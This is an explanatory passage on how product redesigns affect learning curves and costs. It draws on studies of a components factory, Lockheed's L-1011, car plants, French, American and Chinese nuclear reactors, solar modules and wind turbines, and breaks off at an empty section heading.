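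Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, is a much larger change. It would connect 144 GPUs through a midplane, a large circuit board that replaces cables. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that difficulties in making this board had delayed Kyber to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the board has 78 layers, and manufacturers make it by pressing together three 26-layer boards. Without the board, the rack would need more than 20,000 copper cables.

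Nvidia denied that Kyber was late and said its plans had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Chief executive Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up for the delay by selling many more Oberon racks, for both the current Rubin chips and the next version, Rubin Ultra. If so, Nvidia's suppliers will keep building a familiar rack while the chips inside it change again.

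## Factories that make several product generations at once

Irwin and Klenow had to infer the cost of memory chips from prices, and most of their estimates of carry-over were close to zero. A factory's own records allow a better test, especially if the factory makes an old and a new version of a product side by side, because both versions then share managers, buildings and many workers.

Researchers have studied such records from a maker of high-technology components and from the aircraft maker Lockheed. In both cases they found much more carry-over than Irwin and Klenow did.

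### Five generations in one factory

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) analyses ten years of weekly data from a factory that makes high-technology hardware components. The factory is in a developing country, and its unnamed American owner moved all its production there between 2001 and 2004.

By 2011 the factory had made five generations of its main product. Customers expected improvements every 6 to 18 months. Each generation had better components but served the same purpose and was about the same size and shape. Customers kept buying the older generations, so the factory added each new one to its lines and kept making the older ones.

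The factory also made fourteen other kinds of product, which accounted for 14% of its volume. They relied on the same scientific principles, but ranged from a tenth to nine times the size of the main product.

Egelman and colleagues estimated how weekly shipments depended on cumulative output, the number of workers and the mix of products. Doubling cumulative output was associated with 22% more production from the same workforce, or 18% less labour per unit. These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The version published in 2017, *Learning by Doing in Multiproduct Manufacturing*, reaches the same main conclusions.

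They measured how much the generations overlapped with an index equal to the chance that two main-product units picked at random from a week's shipments belong to different generations. The index is 0 if the factory ships one generation, 0.5 if it ships two in equal numbers, and 0.75 if it ships four in equal numbers.

The index rose from 0 to 0.5 between 2005 and 2006 and eventually reached 0.75. After controlling for experience, the workforce and the rest of the product mix, the full rise was associated with 43% higher output. If variety disrupted learning, output should have fallen. The new generations were not easier to build, since engineers rated their production steps as harder on average and workers needed longer training for them.

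The factory's totals also suggest that redesign did little harm. Weekly output grew more than 16-fold while the workforce grew fivefold, so labour per unit fell by more than two-thirds. Cumulative output doubled about 6.2 times over the same period, so labour per unit fell about 17% per doubling, an 83% learning curve. That rate would be ordinary for a product whose design never changed. Part of the improvement may have come from staff at the new site learning what staff at the company's American factories already knew.

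Each cause's contribution is harder to determine. In the model, the fivefold increase in workers multiplied output by only 1.5, which is hard to believe of a labour-intensive factory. If five times the workers could make five times as much, everything else together raised output about threefold, not elevenfold as the model implies. The workforce and cumulative output grew together, so the model's estimates for experience and overlap may include output that came from the extra workers.

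The factory also never stopped making one generation before it started the next, so the 43% doesn't measure the effect of doing so, as Ford did with the Model T.

### How knowledge reached the new generation

Egelman and colleagues next tested whether experience with one product helped the factory make another. They defined the knowledge available for each product as:

knowledge = the product's own cumulative output + γ × the cumulative output of the other products

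Here γ is the share of learning that carries over between products. If it is 0, only experience with a product itself counts, and if it is 1, making a unit of any other product adds as much knowledge as making a unit of that product. The factory's overall knowledge is the average across its products, weighted by how much of each it is currently making. This weighting is an assumption, because the workers made everything together and the records don't break down labour by product.

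They then let γ differ according to which product the experience came from and which it helped. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Experience with | Used for | Estimated carry-over | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older generations | A newer one, in its first year | 3.0 | −0.5 to 6.6 |
| Older generations | A newer one, after its first year | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.7 |
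| Newer generations | An older one | −1.9 | −4.3 to 0.5 |
| Other products | The main product | 6.7 | −3.6 to 17.0 |
| The main product | Other products | −0.1 | −1.2 to 0.9 |

None of these estimates is clearly different from zero. Egelman and colleagues set the last three to zero and re-estimated the first two. The first-year figure stayed at about 3, but its range narrowed to between 0.6 and 5.3.

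A carry-over of 3 would mean that making an old unit gave the factory three times as much useful experience for the new product as making a new unit did. That is implausible, but the range includes 1, which is full carry-over. The range excludes a carry-over as low as 0.1, but only if experience doesn't carry over in the directions set to zero.

A new product benefits greatly if all the experience from making the old one carries over. If the factory has made a million old units and 10,000 new ones, then at its estimated learning rate, workers building only the new product would make about 3.7 times as many units as they would with no carry-over.

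After the first year the estimated carry-over was 0.5, again too uncertain to distinguish from 0 or 1. The result is more sensibly read as a new product getting a head start from the old ones and then improving mainly through its own production, although the model literally implies that the product loses much of its inherited knowledge after a year.

The finding of no transfer between unrelated products is also only weakly supported. The estimates narrowly rule out full carry-over from the main product to the others. In the opposite direction, they are too imprecise to rule out anything of interest.

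Carry-over explains only part of the gain from overlapping generations. When the model includes carry-over, the extra output associated with overlap falls from 43% to about 32%. Egelman and colleagues attribute the rest to other benefits of making the generations together, but don't identify them. They found no sign that the factory had simply improved with time, or that one new kind of test equipment was responsible.

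According to the factory's managers and engineers, much of what carried over concerned testing. While making the early generations, engineers learned to rearrange the test equipment and procedures so that tests ran faster and worked for several generations and custom versions. A new generation could use the improved tests from the start.

Improvements rarely carried over from newer generations to older ones. A manager said the company concentrated on improving the production of newer generations, partly because this required less notice to customers and fewer approvals. If so, the lack of carry-over was partly the company's choice.

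The company also found it more efficient to make changes in blocks, as American bomber makers had done in the war. It first tried this when European Union rules on hazardous substances forced it to alter many products. This is the managers' account, and Egelman and colleagues didn't estimate the saving.

Changes like these are hard to classify as either learning or disruption. Adler and Clark's *Behind the Learning Curve* (1991) models productivity in two departments of an electronic equipment company as a function of cumulative output, engineering changes and worker training. It distinguishes first-order learning, which comes from repeating the work, from second-order learning, which comes from managers' deliberate efforts to improve it. An engineering change can interrupt first-order learning and also put into practice what engineers have learned from repeating the work.

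### Custom versions for individual buyers

The factory coped well with new generations but less well with small variations. Customers asked for particular performance levels, extra tests or a label in a different place, and each version got its own part number. The factory made 1,139 versions of its main product and 5,818 versions of its other products. One engineer said the mix of shells and enclosures on the line was hard to deal with.

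Egelman and colleagues found that output fell as the number of versions per unit shipped rose. The factory's learning appeared to slow as it gained experience, but the slowdown disappeared once they accounted for this effect. A learning curve can therefore seem to flatten because a company is offering more versions of its product, even if the factory is still learning as fast as before.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Customisation is measured as the number of versions divided by the number of units shipped, and units shipped is also the model's outcome. A slow week would raise the measure even if customisation did no harm. Egelman and colleagues repeated the analysis using recent orders to correct for such problems, and the effect remained. But the factory builds almost everything to order, so a period with few orders would still tend to raise the measure and lower shipments.

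They also calculate that reducing the customisation of the main product multiplied output by 2.2. An increase is believable, but the figures are not, because the averages they give for this calculation imply a multiple of about 35, which is impossible when total output grew about 16-fold.

Moving a label could do more harm than introducing a new generation, probably because a new generation stays in production for years. That gives engineers time to improve the process and workers time to practise. A custom version may be a single order. The factory has to find the right parts and instructions each time, and gains little it can reuse.

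### One airliner in two lengths

Lockheed recorded the labour that went into each of its L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners, so carry-over can be estimated more precisely. It built 250 between 1970 and 1984. In 1978 it added the L-1011-500 to the same line as the earlier versions. The new version had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo compartment.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses much the same equation as Egelman and colleagues, but assumes that experience carries over equally in both directions. It estimates the carry-over at 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Alternative versions of the model gave estimates between 0.73 and 0.79.

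With a carry-over of 0.70, the first -500 took about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. If Lockheed had then built the two types in equal numbers, each would have kept taking about 11% more labour than if the company had made only one type. The extra labour would have persisted because each aircraft adds only 0.70 of a unit of experience to the other type.

Benkard considers this carry-over surprisingly low for two such similar aircraft, and expects even less between entirely different ones. Egelman and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that a lot carries over. Both descriptions are fair, because an extra 25% on a new aircraft is a serious expense for its maker but small compared with what Lockheed had already saved. The first L-1011 took about six times as much labour as the 112th.

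The 112th aircraft took the least labour, at 226,000 hours. Labour hours for later aircraft rose well above that before falling again. The -500 variant explains only some of the increase. Lockheed's output also swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year as airlines cut back and recovered, and the company lost experience as workers left or moved to other jobs.

Benkard estimates that Lockheed's experience faded by about 4% a month, so only 61% of it would have remained after a year without production. At the study's learning rate, such a halt would have raised labour per aircraft by about 36%, more than the new design did. Adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve removes most of the gap between the curve and Lockheed's records. Also allowing for incomplete carry-over of experience between designs improves the fit only a little more.

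Benkard also calculated the average hours per aircraft that the whole programme would have needed under other production plans. At a steady rate of about 20 aircraft a year, with the actual mix of versions, the average would have been 385,100 hours. Building only one version would have reduced this by 3%. Building one version at twice the rate would have reduced it by another 13%, because Lockheed would have had less time to forget.

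The penalty for variety would have been larger if the -500 had come earlier or made up more than a fifth of production. But a company in Lockheed's position had more to gain from keeping its production line busy than from refusing to change the design. A new version might even reduce the labour needed per aircraft if it brings in orders that keep experienced workers employed.

The components factory, by contrast, showed no forgetting, possibly because it made millions of units and put some of what it learned into test equipment and procedures. Building an airliner depended more on the practice of individual workers, who might spend up to four weeks on one assembly. That could also explain why only some of the learning carried over between Lockheed's two versions, although two companies are too few to be sure.

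### Variety in car plants

Car plants regularly start making a new model while still producing others. In a 2013 study, Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed three successive variants of a car through one assembly plant. According to Egelman and colleagues, ramping up production of the second variant worsened the defect rate of the first, but ramping up the third did not affect the second.

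Carry-over doesn't account for the harm to the first variant. A new product can benefit from everything the plant has learned and still make the old product worse, for example by taking up the engineers' time. The components factory may have had the same problem, since the estimated effect of newer generations on older ones was negative, though not reliably so.

Levitt, List and Syverson also found that most of the plant's knowledge was not held by its workers. This is encouraging for a company that changes its designs often, because a system for recording defects and tracing their causes is as useful for the next model as for the current one, whereas a worker's speed at fitting a particular door may not be.

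Toyota is the best-known example of a carmaker that combines variety with low cost. Its production system, which other companies have copied as lean manufacturing, relies partly on changing tools quickly, so that a plant can switch between products without a long stop. In the research that Egelman and colleagues review, the drawbacks of variety include slow tool changes, workers forgetting a task between runs, and more complicated scheduling, stock-keeping and quality control on a mixed line.

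Designers can reduce these costs too. If two models share components or standard modules, workers keep practising the same tasks when the line switches from one to the other.

Experience with related models also seems to help. Gopal and colleagues studied survey data from car plants for 1999 to 2007 and found that launching a new product was expensive, but less so at flexible plants that had already built cars on related platforms. Similarly, knowledge at the components factory carried over between generations but not detectably between unrelated products.

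Other work that Egelman and colleagues cite suggests that variety need not raise costs much overall. A 1990 study of more than 1,400 business units found that those with broader product lines had larger market shares and production costs that were hardly any higher. In car assembly, the effect on productivity depended on the kind of variety, such as the number of models, parts or options.

These comparisons probably make variety look cheaper than it would be for an average company. Well-run factories can handle more products, so they are likely to offer more, and their costs may be low because of good management. Most of the studies also compare productivity at a single point in time and don't follow learning over several years. They show that some companies can make many products cheaply, but not that a company could add products to an existing line without raising its costs.

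### Experiments with individual workers

Another problem with the factory studies is that managers chose what to change and when. They could postpone a change that looked disruptive or schedule difficult products for weeks when production was going well. Researchers are therefore measuring carry-over for changes that managers thought their factories could handle.

Egelman and colleagues found signs of this at the components factory. In their basic estimate, raising the share of unrelated products by ten percentage points reduced output by about 6%. When they used recent orders to correct for managers' choices, the estimated loss rose to about 21%.

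In an experiment, the researcher decides who faces which change. Dooper, Etman and Alblas (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of product changes on manufacturing performance*, had people build a Lego machine five times, then a different version of it five times. Half began with a simple version and half with a complex one, which was mostly the simple version with extra parts.

Switching to the complex version slowed people down much more than switching to the simple one. People who had practised on the complex version built the simple one faster than people who started with the simple one, but practice on the simple version gave no such advantage with the complex one.

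The two switches involved the same differences between the machines, so a count of the altered parts would have predicted the same disruption for both. Dooper and colleagues suggest that the initial setback depends on how complex the new parts are, while removing parts matters little. This would help explain why assuming equal carry-over in both directions, as the L-1011 model does, may not suit every product. If so, redesigns that remove parts, like many of Ford's changes to the Model T, would also be less disruptive than those that add them.

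But only eight people built both versions, and their speeds varied widely, probably because some had more experience with Lego. The experiment was too small to show that the complex machine took longer to build on average. The result is a reason to look for the same pattern in factory records, but it doesn't measure how much a factory would lose.

Some of what people learned in the experiment did not depend on the design. After a few builds, people found that picking bricks out of a slotted box was slowing them down, and some emptied the box onto the table. That trick works for any Lego machine, whereas remembering where a particular axle goes helps only with machines that have the same axle.

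In two other laboratory experiments, reported in *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups*, Letmathe and Rößler (2019) found that learning carried over from one production ramp-up to the next, and that people learned new tasks better when they could watch and imitate others. A company may therefore lose less in a redesign if it keeps some experienced workers on the line for newcomers to copy.

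Egelman and colleagues report that in the other experiment, by Schilling and colleagues, people learned faster when they worked on related tasks than when they repeated the same task or switched between unrelated ones. If that also held in factories, some variation in a product would speed up learning. The output gain at the components factory is consistent with this, but a factory faces difficulties that an individual in a laboratory doesn't, such as new tools, late parts and mixed-up instructions.

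The timing of the variety may also matter. Staats and Gino found that workers at a Japanese bank were more productive when they did similar tasks within a day but different tasks over several days. For a factory, this would favour keeping the work steady for a while between changes, as block changes do, over altering it a little every hour.

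## Nuclear reactors, solar panels and wind turbines

A factory that ships millions of units can make up for a redesign within weeks or months. A utility may build only four reactors of one design in fifteen years, so it has far fewer chances to learn. Reactors have become more expensive to build in France and the United States, while solar panels have become much cheaper despite repeated changes to their cells. Wind turbines became cheaper as they got larger, until some manufacturers ran into expensive faults and called for turbines to stop getting larger.

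### France's standard reactors

France began building pressurised water reactors in 1971 and had built 58 by the end of the century. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, considers this the most successful expansion of nuclear power in any industrialised country. The state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in bulk, managed construction itself, and built each design several times before moving to the next. Its chief executive, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers with a clever improvement to save it for the next series: "right now, we change nothing". EDF therefore introduced design changes in blocks, as was done with wartime bombers, but the blocks were years apart.

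The early series used designs licensed from the American company Westinghouse. EDF then moved to larger reactors, adapted the American design to use more French components (the P'4 series), and finished with an entirely French design, the N4.

Grubler had no cost data for individual reactors, so he divided the programme's total construction spending for each year among the reactors under construction, assuming a typical pattern of spending over each project. He estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt of capacity rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the first reactors and the N4s.

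In 2012 the French audit office published actual costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but much too high for the late ones. They estimated that costs rose by a factor of about 1.5. The table combines Grubler's construction times with average audited costs, in 2010 euros and excluding interest.

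| Series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Average construction time (months) | Average cost per kilowatt (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,440 |

The figure of 1.5 compares the first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, with the last, at Civaux. The other N4 pair, at Chooz, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim, and the N4 average is 65% above the CP0 average. So costs rose a lot, though far less than Grubler thought.

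Within each of the last three series, however, the first pair of reactors was the most expensive. Later pairs cost 22% less on average in the P4 series, 12% less in the P'4 and 23% less in the N4. Some of that difference may be one-off engineering work charged to the first pair. The older 900-megawatt reactors show no such pattern, and in the CP0 series the first pair was the cheapest. EDF built more than one pair of the same series at nine sites, and the second pair was cheaper at five of them and more expensive at four. Other differences between projects often outweighed any savings from repetition.

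Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried to separate the causes statistically, which was difficult with only 29 pairs of reactors because reactor size, total experience and construction time rose together. An ordinary regression was inconclusive, so they used a method that first combines variables that move together. In their results, each reactor that EDF had already completed raised the cost of the next by 1.2%. The increase was 0.5 percentage points smaller if the earlier reactor was in the same size class, and another 0.6 points smaller if it was of the same type. Building one more copy therefore left costs about level, while building a reactor of another size and type raised them. The individual percentages are uncertain because the method divides the effect among variables that are too closely correlated to separate reliably.

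Grubler blames the increase mainly on the move to larger reactors, the redesign around French components and, above all, the N4 reactor, which had trouble with its digital control system. A poor layout of the N4's hot and cold pipes also led to a large leak in 1998 and another redesign. Demand for electricity had grown less than planned, and EDF spread its last orders over more years to keep its suppliers and their skilled staff in work, which probably also raised costs.

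### The same builder and the same design

In *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, the 2013 working version of a 2015 article, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined the French data with American data. In the United States, many firms built reactors to many designs, so the two countries together offer a better test of standardisation than France alone.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel divided each country's past experience into four kinds, according to whether the same firm had managed construction and whether the reactor was the same model. Only experience of the same firm with the same model clearly lowered costs. They say that a firm's second reactor of a model costs 12.4% less than its first, but their estimate is an elasticity of −0.124, which normally means a saving of about 8% for each doubling of experience, or a 92% learning curve.

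The reactor study found no useful carry-over of experience from one model to another, even within the same firm, or between firms building the same model. Lockheed's carry-over between two versions of an airliner was much higher, at 0.70. Experience with other reactor models was even associated with longer construction times. Later reactors were probably harder to build in ways the equations didn't capture, since the experience itself is unlikely to have slowed anyone down.

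Countries that built fewer reactor models at once also finished reactors faster, perhaps because regulators had fewer designs to assess and suppliers could make the same parts in quantity. The estimates imply that construction times in the United States would have been 9% to 17% shorter if it had concentrated on as few models as France did.

Innovation, however, was associated with higher costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured innovation by a country's stock of nuclear patents and found that a 10% larger stock was associated with costs about 14% higher. They think this is because most nuclear innovation aimed to improve safety. A safer reactor can be worth the extra money, but cost per kilowatt doesn't include that benefit. A national patent count is also a crude measure of how much any one design changed.

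The two studies disagree about how reactor size affects cost. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that larger French reactors cost more per megawatt. In the combined data, a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per megawatt, even after allowing for its longer construction. Each large increase in size in France came with a new design, so the French data alone can't separate the effect of size from the effect of design. If the combined estimate is right, the higher French costs came from the new designs, or from something else that changed over those years, rather than from size.

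### Regulation as a rival explanation

Repeating a design has not been enough to reduce the cost of American nuclear plants. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 of these plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that the country had built most, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

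Regulation is an alternative explanation. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke describes how a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant led to new federal rules that affected 88 reactors already being licensed or built. Some of the rules required changes to existing work. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island allows a cleaner comparison because it affected American regulators much more than French ones. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that construction times rose by about 31% in the United States after the accident, with no clear change in France.

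Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They quote a 1988 government database that lists many causes, including the spread of safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, and work that crews had to redo. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules account for only part of that increase.

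Regulation and design change are also hard to treat as competing explanations for nuclear costs. When a regulator orders new pipe supports in a half-built plant, the rule causes the extra cost, but much of that cost comes from redesigning and rebuilding the pipes. A "standard" American design also covered only the reactor, and much of the rest of the plant differed from site to site. Later plants therefore had less in common with earlier ones than the word "standard" implies, and builders often had to change them partway through construction.

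### Reactors under construction in the 2020s

Researchers long argued about nuclear costs using mostly French and American data. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) points out that the main earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

China now has the largest nuclear construction programme. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Builders usually finish a reactor in five or six years. According to New Kerala (2026), citing an official energy report, China builds reactors in batches of six to ten. It started building six in 2025 and two more in early 2026.

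This fits the case for standardisation, but Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to China's replacement of imported components with domestic ones, some of which, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much. China also had stable regulation, cheap state finance and steady orders. Between 2005 and 2010 it ramped up construction with about 30 reactors of two domestic models, so its suppliers could repeat the same work many times. Later it introduced more advanced designs with extra safety features, and costs did not jump as they had in France. The figures come from public sources in China, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data from the country are largely missing.

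Britain is copying a reactor design more closely. EDF has said that it is building the second reactor at Hinkley Point C 20 to 30% faster than the identical first one. In July 2025 the British government approved Sizewell C, which repeats the Hinkley design, at an estimated £38 billion. Its backers expect it to cost about a fifth less than Hinkley, but forecasts made at the start of construction have a poor record in the nuclear industry. American plants begun after 1970 overran their estimates by an average of 241%, according to a survey that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite.

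### Solar panels

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that the cost of making solar panels fell 96%, from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They examined how much of this fall came from practice in the factory and how much from research and scale.

They started with an equation for the cost of a module. In simplified form:

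cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (power of the module × yield)

Factory costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and they fall per module as factories get bigger. A module's power depends on its area and its efficiency, the share of sunlight it turns into electricity.

Several of these quantities improved at once, so Kavlak and colleagues divided each saving among them in proportion to the logarithm of each improvement. For example, the cost of silicon fell by $10.32 per watt between 1980 and 2001. About $4.40 of that came from cheaper silicon and $3.80 from using less of it. Higher efficiency contributed $1.70, because each gram produced more power, and better yield contributed $0.50.

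Over the whole period and all costs, the savings were spread widely.

| Change, 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Main cause, according to Kavlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 23% | research |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 21% | half research, half scale |
| Cheaper silicon | 16% | chip industry, later scale |
| Less silicon per wafer | 14% | research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | research |
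| Larger factories | 11% | scale |
| Higher yield | 7% | learning by doing |

The remaining change in factory costs offset about 4% of the total fall. When the changes are grouped by cause, research accounts for 59% of the fall, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

The last figure depends heavily on how learning by doing is defined. Kavlak and colleagues counted a saving as learning by doing only if it was incremental and came from routine production, and in practice they counted only improvements in yield. They acknowledge that routine production may also have helped manufacturers use less silicon and larger wafers. Crediting it with half the savings from those two changes raises its share to about 20%. Some of the research also took place on experimental production lines, where engineers were presumably applying what they had learned from problems on ordinary lines.

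Even so, keeping the 1980 design would have been very expensive. By the equation above, modules with the efficiency, wafer size and silicon usage of 1980, but the yield, factory size and silicon price of 2012, would have cost about $11 per watt. If non-silicon materials had also become cheaper through scale, they would have cost about $6 per watt, compared with the actual 2012 cost of $1.08.

Makers have replaced the standard cell twice since then. Until the late 2010s most cells had a plain aluminium layer across the back. The next type, PERC, added a thin film that reduced losses at the back of the cell, and took over most of the market within a few years. By 2024 another type, TOPCon, had replaced PERC as the most common. In 2025 modules sold for around 10 cents per watt, less than a tenth of what they had cost to make in 2012.

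That price exaggerates the fall in costs, because Chinese makers had built far too many factories and many were selling at a loss. But there is little sign that the new cells interrupted the decline. One reason is that each kept most of the old process. A PERC line was an ordinary line with a few added steps, and a TOPCon line could reuse many PERC machines. Wafers were still sawn from silicon ingots, and finished cells still went behind the same kind of glass. Heterojunction cells are also very efficient but need a largely different production line, and they have spread much more slowly.

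The changes were expensive for manufacturers that had invested heavily in PERC, which had to convert or close production lines, some of them nearly new. Equipment seems to have been the larger loss, as it was at Ford in 1927, though PERC lines were much cheaper to replace than Ford's equipment.

### Wind turbines

A Danish wind turbine of the early 1980s typically had a rotor about 15 metres across and produced about 55 kilowatts. The largest model from the Danish maker Vestas produces 15 megawatts, and its 236-metre rotor sweeps nearly 250 times the area.

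A larger rotor catches more wind, and a wind farm with fewer turbines needs fewer foundations and cables. Costs fell as turbines grew, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite an estimate that the cost of wind power falls by more than 10% with each doubling of capacity. But a blade twice as long sweeps four times the area and, if it keeps the same proportions, weighs eight times as much. Designers therefore have to find and test lighter structures and stronger bearings rather than simply enlarge an old turbine.

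Larger turbines also give manufacturers fewer units to learn from. A one-gigawatt wind farm needs about 333 turbines of 3 megawatts but only 67 of 15 megawatts. On a 90% learning curve, the cost of the last unit relative to the first is about 28% higher after 67 units than after 333. The larger design is worthwhile only if it saves more per megawatt than this lost learning adds.

In 2023 the German company Siemens Energy disclosed faults in the blades and bearings of the newest onshore turbines from its subsidiary Siemens Gamesa. It took a charge of €1.6 billion for the quality problems and lost €4.6 billion that year, mostly because of its wind business. In July 2024 a blade 107 metres long broke off one of GE Vernova's new offshore turbines near Massachusetts. The company blamed poor bonding at the factory and said its inspections should have caught the problem. The design may have been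 sound, but production faults like this one are more likely while a factory is still learning to make a new blade.

By then, executives at several Western makers were arguing that the industry was replacing its turbines too fast. Makers and their suppliers could not recover the cost of tooling for one model before customers wanted the next. GE cut its range of onshore turbines to a few "workhorse" models that it planned to build in large numbers, and in 2024 it dropped plans for an 18-megawatt offshore turbine. But another Western maker, Siemens Gamesa, went on to test a prototype of more than 20 megawatts.

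Chinese makers also kept introducing larger turbines. In 2024 Dongfang Electric unveiled a 26-megawatt turbine, and several of its rivals had models of 16 megawatts or more. The price of Chinese onshore turbines fell by more than half between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that frequent redesign does not always prevent a maker from cutting costs.

Volume probably explains part of the difference. China installed about 80 gigawatts of wind power in 2024, around two-thirds of the world's total, so a Chinese maker can build hundreds of turbines of one model before replacing it a year or two later. Chinese makers also have cheaper suppliers nearby. But their prices are weak evidence of their costs. In October 2024 twelve of them signed a pact against selling below cost, which suggests that some of the low prices reflected reduced profits. Their largest turbines are also too new to have a long reliability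 record, and the faults in Siemens Gamesa's turbines came to light only after customers had been running them.

### Why linked parts slow learning

A simple mathematical model offers one reason these technologies improved at such different rates. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. The parts can also be steps in a production process, such as moving a box across a room. Changing one part means also changing any parts that depend on it.

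Improvement happens by trial and error:

1. The maker picks a part at random.
2. It replaces that part and every part that depends on it.
3. Each replacement gets a new cost at random.
4. If the replacements together cost less than the old parts did, the maker keeps them. Otherwise it keeps the old ones.

Suppose a new part is equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 100, and each existing part costs 10. If the maker can change one part alone, it has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a cheaper one. If two parts must change together, their new costs must total less than 20, and the chance is only 1 in 50. With three parts, the chance is about 1 in 222.

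The chances get worse as costs fall, and they get worse faster when more parts are linked.

| Parts that must change together | Chance of success when each part costs 10 | Chance when each part costs 5 | Eventual fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 1,778 | 21% |
| 4 | 1 in 938 | 1 in 15,000 | 16% |

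Halving the cost of a single part makes the next success half as likely. Halving the cost of three linked parts makes it an eighth as likely. In general, if d parts must change together, halving the cost takes about 2^d times as many attempts as the maker has made so far. That gives a curve of the same form as Wright's:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

γ measures the difficulty of finding a cheaper version of a single part, and it equals 1 in the example. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative output, this is an ordinary learning curve, and with three linked parts it is almost exactly the familiar 80% curve.

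The number of parts doesn't affect the eventual rate of improvement. A product with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part depends on equally few others, though it takes longer to reach that rate.

In real products, some parts have more connections than others. Each part improves at the rate of the easiest change that includes it, and the whole product eventually improves only as fast as its slowest-improving part. Suppose nine parts can each change alone, but a tenth can change only together with three of the others. The nine soon become cheap, and the tenth makes up most of the cost. From then on, the product's cost stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when someone finds a better version of the tenth part.

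### How far the model explains the three cases

Solar panels fit the model well. Glass makers could make cheaper glass while others worked on thinner wafers or better cells, and most of these changes required few other changes. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* quotes Jessika Trancik, who worked on both the model and the solar study, on "the importance of having many different 'knobs' to turn". The changes were not completely independent, since larger wafers, for example, could lower yield.

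A reactor's parts are much more tightly connected. A larger core needs different pumps, pipes and steam generators, and perhaps a different building. Each change may also require a new safety analysis. If γ is 1, the 8% saving per doubling that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found corresponds to about eight linked parts in the formula, and the 20% that Kavlak and colleagues report for solar modules corresponds to about three. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured γ separately, and a reactor part may be harder to improve than a solar one. McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the model by counting the connections in real designs and comparing the counts with how fast costs fell, but they did not do this themselves.

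Wind turbines probably fall between nuclear reactors and solar panels. A maker can improve a turbine's control software without touching the blades, but a longer blade puts more load on the bearings, tower and foundation. Makers competing to build larger turbines therefore relied on the kind of change that is least likely to succeed in the model.

The model can't explain why reactor costs rose, because the maker in it rejects every change that raises costs. Costs in the model can only fall or stay the same. The model also assumes that trying and rejecting a change costs nothing. That is roughly true for solar cells, because a maker can try a new coating on a few hundred cells and throw them away, and a gigawatt of solar power takes about two million 500-watt modules. But a single reactor supplies a gigawatt of nuclear power, and if its new pipe layout turns out badly, as at the N4 reactors,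 the owner has to repair it. The model also leaves out changes that a maker accepts for reasons other than cost, such as safety or national pride in a French design.

The model also leaves out the practice workers lose when a part changes. Its costs fall only because the maker keeps making changes, so a complete freeze would stop all improvement. Abernathy and Wayne argue the opposite. The two views are easier to reconcile if most of a product stays the same while one part changes, because practice on the other parts stays useful.

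Connections between parts also can't explain why the same technology had such different results across countries. A speaker at Harvard's Belfer Center contrasted small, simple solar panels with large, complicated reactors, but added that a technology can work in one country and fail in another because of differences in institutions, suppliers and finance. Chinese and American reactors have broadly similar parts, but China kept its costs stable with steady orders and regulation, while American builders often changed plants they had already begun.

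## When a design change costs learning and when it does not

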